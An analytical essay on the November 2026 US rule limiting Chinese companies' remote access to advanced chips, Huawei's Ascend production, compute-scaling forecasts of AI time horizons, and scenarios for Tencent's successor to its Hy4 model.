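### What the November 2026 rule does

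On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later, while the agency was still collecting comments. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP.

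A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

In 16-bit arithmetic the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. Twelve million divided by 15,832 is just under 758, so the 758th H100 puts a data centre over the threshold. National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure for H100s, 334 for B200s and 223 for B300s. The B300's high rating comes from its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, so a company that trains in 8 or 16 bits would get less useful work out of 223 B300s than out of 757 H100s.

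Seven hundred and fifty chips are very few for training a flagship model. The table assumes 25% utilisation and chips as fast as the H100. Its Hy4 row again assumes 20 trillion training tokens.

| Training run | FLOP | On 100,000 chips | On 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | 3.5×10^24 | 39 hours | 218 days |
| Hy4 pre-training | 5.9×10^24 | 66 hours | 1 year |
| Four times Hy4 | 2.4×10^25 | 11 days | 4 years |
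| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 234 days | 85 years |

The times for 100,000 chips are optimistic for the Oracle lease, because its chips were to be spread across several data centres. If Oracle had split them equally among four sites that could not work together on one training run, training Hunyuan-Large at one site would have taken six and a half days. Even so, one site would have finished a run four times the size of Hy4's in about six weeks.

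A cluster below the threshold could still train a model like Hunyuan-A13B in a little over three months, or hold 75 copies of the 8-bit version of Hy4 for answering users. Serving a popular agent would take a far larger cluster, and ChinaTalk points out that the rule will apply to large inference deployments as well as training.

If a company rented 750 chips in each of twenty places and spread a training run across them, the rule would almost certainly count their computing power together. It adds up the computing power in "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, and a digital connection between distant sites can count as a link. Separate small experiments might not link the sites, so on the rule's wording a company could perhaps still rent many small clusters for research, if its suppliers were comfortable with that reading. If a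 data centre's operator can't or won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

### What happens to existing leases

Leases that began before the rule are not permanently exempt. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a data centre that already supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and a pending application is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though lawyers generally take it to mean the 12 million threshold.

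If Datasection really rents Tencent about 15,000 B200s, it is some 45 times over the threshold. The restriction applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, so the chips aren't exempt for being in Japan and Australia, which are close American allies. In addition, even ordinary shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. American-owned buyers such as Oracle are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, but they are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese companies.

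BIS also now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had understood the law differently, and BIS is inviting them to report their own violations. A company that rents most of a data centre's computing power to one Chinese customer may therefore prefer to end the lease early.

On Tencent's November earnings call, Lau said everyone in China would have less advanced computing "no matter when you actually started leasing", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. This fits his warning that the next Hunyuan may take longer. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad and that it was still assessing the impact.

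### How firmly the rule will hold

The rule has several gaps. For example, it doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company could in principle rent a large cluster in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this, and the pressure on Oracle suggests that American cloud companies would be reluctant to rent out such a cluster anyway.

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements that a user sees, are exempt if they only rank, filter or suggest existing content and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance. One short-video company, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which operates the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the known rented chips are. Tencent could benefit too. If it ran its advertising and content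 recommendation systems on rented chips abroad, it could free chips in China for training, although Chinese limits on exporting user data might prevent this.

The exemption is less secure than it looks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the introduction to the rule contradicts its operative text. According to the introduction, data centres that serve recommender systems may continue for only 90 days without a licence.

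BIS might also grant licences. It will review applications case by case but has published no criteria. Chinese companies have little reason to expect approval, since BIS recently returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia without acting on them. WilmerHale's lawyers, however, doubt that BIS has clear authority to regulate computing as a service. BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, but Congress never passed it.

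Chips can also reach Chinese companies through intermediaries. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk calculates that each 10% of China's rented computing that the rule stops will put China's large clusters a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six months in the title of its analysis would correspond to stopping roughly half of the rented computing. Enforcement will mostly determine how much of the rented supply disappears, and its first real test is the February deadline.

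### Why Chinese chips suit inference first

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its newest, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. Both have the same processor, whose 8-bit speed Epoch AI puts at about half that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The versions differ in their memory, which largely determines what each is good for.

Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. Chinese factories can make only a little of it, so Huawei used a slower kind that is easier to get for the 950PR, which has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT uses HBM and has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, similar to an H100.

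The slower memory is adequate for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's question. The model processes many tokens at once during prefill, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it reads from memory. Writing the answer requires more memory bandwidth, so Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for work that needs the extra bandwidth, including training.

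Large training runs make heavier demands on links, software and reliability. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does well on links within one system, joining 384 Ascend chips in a single fast network, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's equivalent. But a run on 10,000 chips would need 27 of these systems, which would have to exchange corrections over slower connections. Each Ascend chip is also half as fast as an H100, so a run needs twice as many to finish in the same time. If the two chips failed equally often, the Ascend run would stop twice as often.

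Software affects all of these problems because it schedules traffic between chips and restarts a run after a failure. Nvidia's CUDA has been in use for many more years than Huawei's CANN. James, in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, reports that CANN now has more than four million developers but still trails CUDA by a wide margin. For this reason, Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to reach a lower share of their peak speed in practice. A broken chip disrupts inference less than training, because another copy of the model can take over.

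### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has shown that its chips can train a large model. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips at about 50% utilisation. For Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, it reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 chips, close to the 33% of 16-bit peak that DeepSeek-V3's training reached on H800s.

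Those are Huawei's own figures, for models its engineers designed around its own hardware. Other developers have found it harder to train on Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, and despite help from Huawei's engineers, it went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference. According to a TechNode headline, DeepSeek now plans to train V5 on Huawei hardware. If it succeeds, that will be much stronger evidence for Huawei's chips than Pangu is, because DeepSeek has to compete with models trained on Nvidia chips and has no Ascend chips to sell.

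On paper, Tencent could train a model of Hy4's size on 950DTs. Ten thousand of them would take 55 days at 25% utilisation, or 92 days at 15%. A run four times as large would need 40,000 chips for the same time. These estimates assume that Tencent's engineers could get their newly rebuilt training software to work well on a different kind of chip. That work would probably delay the first model trained on the new chips, even if later ones went smoothly.

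### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The total has the peak speed of 880,000 H100s.

| Chip | Estimated 2026 production | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower Chinese-made memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
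| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips are therefore the version designed for prefill. Another 430,000 are an older model that uses up Huawei's stock of foreign memory, so Huawei may not be able to make that many again in 2027.

Replacing the Oracle lease alone would take a large share of what remains. If Oracle's 100,000 chips were H100s, Tencent would need about 200,000 950DT chips to match their peak speed, nearly two-thirds of the year's production. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, the 950DTs would cost $4 billion, about a third of Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent could afford that, but it would have to outbid nearly every other company in China that wants to train a large model.

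Huawei's supply also looks small beside Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, 26 times Huawei's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had earlier put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's, even under deliberately generous assumptions, including that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese-made chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older forecast, found that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make several million Ascend processors a year if it gave them priority. But a processor is of little use for training without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced in 2028,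 its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

As Chinese memory production grows, the processors will become a larger part of the problem. SMIC can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer does. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more or larger pieces of silicon into each chip. This raises the risk that a single defect will ruin an expensive chip.

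Other Chinese companies design AI chips. Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful in China. But some Chinese designers have relied on factories abroad, and the November rule makes that harder too. It removes ways for a foreign manufacturer to certify that a chip doesn't need a licence. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea have begun to pause deliveries to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

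### Will the curbs speed up Chinese supply?

Tencent's management expects the US restrictions to accelerate the supply of Chinese chips. This is plausible, because a manufacturer is more willing to build a factory when its customers can't buy elsewhere, and engineers improve software faster when large companies depend on it. According to ServerNews, Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

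If the 960DT delivers the planned doubling, it will roughly match the arithmetic speed of an H100 or H200. The Institute for Progress had not expected a Huawei chip of that class before the end of 2027. But Huawei announced the earlier date before the November rule, so the rule can't have prompted it. A launch date is also little evidence of how many chips Huawei can make, and the new chip needs the same scarce memory.

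More demand won't produce much more HBM in the next year. Huawei could already sell nearly everything it made, because Beijing had been steering companies away from Nvidia since 2025. Memory makers need time to install equipment and reduce the number of faulty stacks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. The added supply would help a model Tencent trains in 2028 far more than the successor to Hy4.

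Chinese chips could help that successor indirectly by taking over inference. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 production would equal about 88,000 H100s in peak speed, nearly as much as Tencent's whole estimated stock. If half of Tencent's H800s and H200s now run inference and Ascend chips took over all of that work, the number available for training would double. That would provide half a generation's growth in computing power, assuming each generation needs four times as much as the last and efficiency doesn't improve. Tencent may have already moved some inference to Chinese chips, in which case the remaining gain is smaller.

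## What does a compute limit imply for capabilities over the next few years?

The effect of a chip shortage on capabilities depends on how many developers it affects. If only Tencent stops adding chips, its models keep improving with new methods from other developers, but it falls behind them. If all Chinese companies stop, fewer experiments take place in China, but the companies can still learn from American papers and models. If the whole industry stops, nobody runs larger experiments, and new methods arrive more slowly.

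### How long can the leaders keep adding chips?

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed the electric power of its data centres over several years. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. Tencent's entire stock, estimated at 94,000 H100-equivalents, is slightly smaller than what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023.

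The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, and that perhaps 16 million of these were running. The five developers with the most chips probably used less than half of the running stock, so for now OpenAI and Anthropic can add computing power faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share of it.

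The two companies can't keep this up for long. If they start with a fifth of the world's stock and quadruple their chips every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chip production allows. For them to keep growing fourfold, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would take that to $4 trillion, nearly 4% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

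Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps and wait to see what each step earns. OpenAI's figures showed no such slowdown by the end of 2025, but its forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 suggests a mild one. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. An industry-wide limit therefore probably won't have much effect before 2028, whereas Tencent already faces one.

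### Time horizons when compute grows more slowly

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take on a set of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% in a stricter version. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

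From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They start by assuming that the horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A·C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Next, they assume that efficiency improves through experiments:

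dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The higher λ is, the more extra experiments speed up the search for better methods. The higher β is, the more sharply the difficulty of finding better methods rises as efficiency improves.

When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. If A ran ahead, the growing difficulty of finding methods would slow it down, and if it lagged, the growing number of experiments would speed it up. Provided training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the result is

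growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The horizon and training compute have both grown at roughly steady rates, which implies that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated γ at 0.454, so doubling the training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. After allowing for differences between models and tests, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for how each model divided its compute between parameters and data raised this to 95%. The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and the gains levelled off a little in the largest models.

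One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

A slowdown would delay longer tasks more than shorter ones. If growth in the length of task that models can complete halves on a certain date, every later doubling takes twice as long. On the old seven-month trend, a milestone six doublings beyond that date would arrive 42 months late. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

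### The trend has since sped up

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and at that rate they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins after that, so the 2033 date already looks much too late.

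Faster growth in compute doesn't explain the change. OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled in 2025, if the split between research and inference described earlier is right. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so their model would predict roughly threefold growth in the horizon.

One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which gave large gains while using little compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, also found tenfold yearly growth. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

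AI systems also do more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's work on AI research. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this effect because it assumes that experiments are the only input to better methods. They also tested a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

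Horizons are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons may also overstate progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports, based on OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real research tasks its models complete at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. METR's tasks need answers that a program can check, and much real work doesn't have such answers.

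The new trend casts more doubt on the forecast's dates than on its central idea. AI systems that do research also need chips, as do the experiments they design.

### One company's limit and everyone's limit

In the same equations, the effect of a freeze depends heavily on who stops adding chips. The table covers three years and starts from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of an efficiency gain of 3.5 times a year. For the industry-wide freeze, it uses their λ/β of 0.95 for OpenAI and a λ between 0.5 and 1.

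| Who stops adding chips | Gain in efficiency | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 43-fold | 35-fold, on the old seven-month trend |
| One company, which gets all the new methods | 43-fold | 5.5-fold |
| The whole industry | 5- to 8-fold | 2- to 2.6-fold |

If the whole industry's stock of chips is fixed, it still finds better methods, but each one takes longer to find than the last. If only one company's stock is fixed, that company avoids most of the slowdown by using methods that others discover. If the stock of all Chinese companies were frozen, the result would fall between the last two rows of the table, and closer to the middle row as long as American methods reach China quickly.

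### How much faster does research go with more chips?

A simpler rule connects research compute directly to the pace of progress. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes it as

pace = φ(F) · (research compute)^ε

In a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, a developer progresses faster when it has more compute and when its existing models are more capable, since better models help with research. Gan makes the pace proportional to the square root of compute, so sixteen times the compute gives four times the pace at the same level of capability.

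Gan lists the exponent of one half as an assumption. An exponent below one is plausible because experiments run at the same time overlap, and the best ideas usually get tested first. But nobody has measured the exponent well, and its value makes a large difference.

In Gan's example, a developer goes from having AI that automates software engineering to having AI that surpasses top experts in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed, with compute doubling every six months. The table uses the same 18 months but changes the exponent.

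| Exponent ε | Pace with 16 times the compute | Months with half the research compute | Months if the stock stops growing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 times | 20.6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 22.1 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 23.0 | 43 |
| 1 | 16 times | 23.4 | 61 |

Halving research compute delays capabilities by only three to five months, because the stock of compute keeps doubling and soon makes up the loss. If the stock stops growing, the delay is between six months and three and a half years.

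Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives another example of how much growth in compute helps. A developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its stock has quadrupled during that year. A company with a fixed stock would still need half.

Neither paper accounts for copying, so the times in the table are too long for a follower that can learn from others. They also assume that a more capable model makes research up to ten times as fast, which is another guess.

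### When a training run starts late

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low (2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

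The estimate is so small because it assumes that research continues. Anthropic's engineers can keep testing methods on the same chips, so a run that starts in January benefits from anything they learn in November and December. The main loss is the help they would have had from the new model if it had been ready sooner. The estimated two to three days are equivalent to roughly 5–7% of six weeks' progress. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to offset some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

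Delaying the use of each new model in research has a larger effect, because it slows every later step. Anthropic has agreed to wait 14 days before using new frontier models this way. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates a 37-day delay for superintelligence.

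Tencent can't assume that a late run would do it as little harm as it did Anthropic. Anthropic chose to postpone one stage of training and kept its chips, which were equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A company that loses chips has to cut experiments as well as the final run, and it doesn't know when the shortage will end.

An interruption also causes less delay when the stock of chips is growing. In Gan's example, with ε at one half, stopping all research for the first six weeks delays the end by about 15 days if the stock keeps growing, because the developer makes up the missed work later with more chips. With a fixed stock, the same stop delays the end by the full six weeks.

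For Tencent, a permanent loss is a more realistic example. Suppose it does rent the equivalent of 34,000 H100s from Datasection, and the new US rule ends the lease. Its estimated total would fall from 128,000 to 94,000. If its research compute falls in proportion and ε is one half, research slows by 14%, and Tencent loses about seven weeks of progress in a year. Values of ε between 0.25 and 1 give losses of four to 14 weeks. These figures leave out whatever Tencent can learn from other companies.

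### How far behind are Chinese models?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to that gap because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

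Other estimates are similar. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. He runs one of those companies, so his figure is less useful as independent evidence.

None of these estimates is specific to Tencent. Tencent reports that Hy4 scores 44.4 on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of agents working through a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4. If the scores are percentages of tasks completed, Hy4 fails 25% more often than GPT-6.1 Sol and 65% more often than Claude Opus 5.5. We can't convert that gap into a lag in months without knowing how quickly American models' scores rose. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest to American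 ones in agentic coding, so Hy4's disadvantage may be larger in other kinds of work.

### Will copying keep the gap to months?

The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates from past gains that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk suspects that followers make up a little more time than that, because training data and practice tasks get much cheaper a few months after the leaders buy them.

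Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is the same as reducing the advantage fourfold, which agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves a follower several times its compute. Other ratios follow directly:

| American advantage in computing | Months behind, with distillation | Months behind, without it |
|---|---|---|
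| 16 times | 6.5 | 13 |
| 32 times | 9.75 | 16.25 |
| 64 times | 13 | 19.5 |

These months measure how long ago American developers were at China's present level. Chinese companies may need more or less time than that to reach today's frontier.

Copying therefore shortens the gap but doesn't stop it from growing. If American developers quadruple their computing power each year and Chinese developers double theirs, the gap grows by 3.25 months a year, even if distillation continues to work as well as it does now. The gap grows twice as fast for a Chinese company that adds no chips.

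So far, the steady gap is consistent with both views. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in overall computing had hardly changed, so copying hasn't yet had to make up for a rapidly widening gap. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because America is building data centres quickly and China can't easily get chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that it may already be widening. In the longer run, Chinese chip production could reverse the trend.

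Distillation may also get harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect answers for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data such customers collect by 90–99%. But coding agents still have to show the actions they take on a customer's computer, and Chinese developers can train on those. Anthropic also expects people to find ways around its safeguards.

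The gap seems more likely to widen than not, though probably gradually. If the computing advantage doubles once or twice by the end of 2028 and distillation remains as useful as it is now, the best Chinese models will be about 10 to 13 months behind. If distillation stopped working, they would be 16 to 20 months behind. A few more months of lag would matter little to a customer who wants a cheap model for office work, but more in AI research, where a better model helps build the next one.

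### Three scenarios for the successor to Hy4

The scenarios below assume that Hy4's pre-training took 5.9×10^24 FLOP, based on 20 trillion tokens, and that Tencent uses a fifth of its chips for the final training run, at 25% utilisation. They also assume that Tencent's efficiency improves two- to threefold a year and that the frontier's effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the rate implied by the Institute for Progress's figures. Times are measured from the Hy4 preview in August 2026.

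| Scenario | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Size of the run, compared with Hy4's | Preview | Effective compute, compared with Hy4's | Change in distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licences, similar size | 94,000 | 1–2 times | March–June 2027 | 1.4–5 times | 0–7 months further behind |
| No licences, larger model | 94,000 | 4 times | July–October 2027 | 7–14 times | 1 month closer to 4 months further behind |
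| Licences granted | 128,000–159,000 | 4–10 times | May–August 2027 | 6–30 times | 6 months closer to 2 months further behind |

In the first scenario, Tencent accepts a smaller increase in training compute and relies on better data and post-training. Even a run twice the size of Hy4's would take about a month on a fifth of Tencent's chips, so a shortage of chips for the final run would not prevent a spring release. If Whitfill and colleagues' γ holds for Tencent, the new model would handle tasks 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as Hy4 can. Training figures showing a run well over twice the size of Hy4's, or a release later than June, would rule out this scenario.

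The second scenario seems the most likely. Lau has warned of a longer wait, and Tencent's recent spending suggests that it wants larger models. A training run four times the size of Hy4's would take about two months on a fifth of Tencent's chip stock, or four months if Hy4 used 40 trillion tokens. If the final run takes 10–23% of research computing, as it did at other developers, the whole project, including experiments, would need 14–32% of the chip stock for a year. That is feasible, but it leaves less for WorkBuddy. If Tencent released a model of this size before summer, that would show it has more usable chips than these estimates allow. If the model came out in late 2027 and its training run was no larger than Hy4's, either the shortage of research chips would be worse than assumed or something other than chips would be holding Tencent back.

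The third scenario requires either that Washington license Tencent's foreign leases, or that Beijing let in the remaining H200s that Washington has approved and Nvidia resume shipments. Tencent controls none of these decisions. The licence would keep about 34,000 H100-equivalents available, while the H200s would add 65,000. A training run ten times the size of Hy4's would then take roughly three to three and a half months. The chips would have to be available by early 2027 to affect this model. If no licence is granted by the 17 February deadline and H200 shipments stay suspended, the scenario fails. If the chips are available and Tencent still releases a model of Hy4's size, chips were probably not its main constraint.

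If AI assistance has doubled the leaders' pace and Tencent gets none of the benefit, all three scenarios are too optimistic about Tencent's position, and the second scenario would leave it five to nine months further behind. An independent comparison that used the same tests to find when American models first matched Hy4 and its successor would be a better check than Tencent's own scores.
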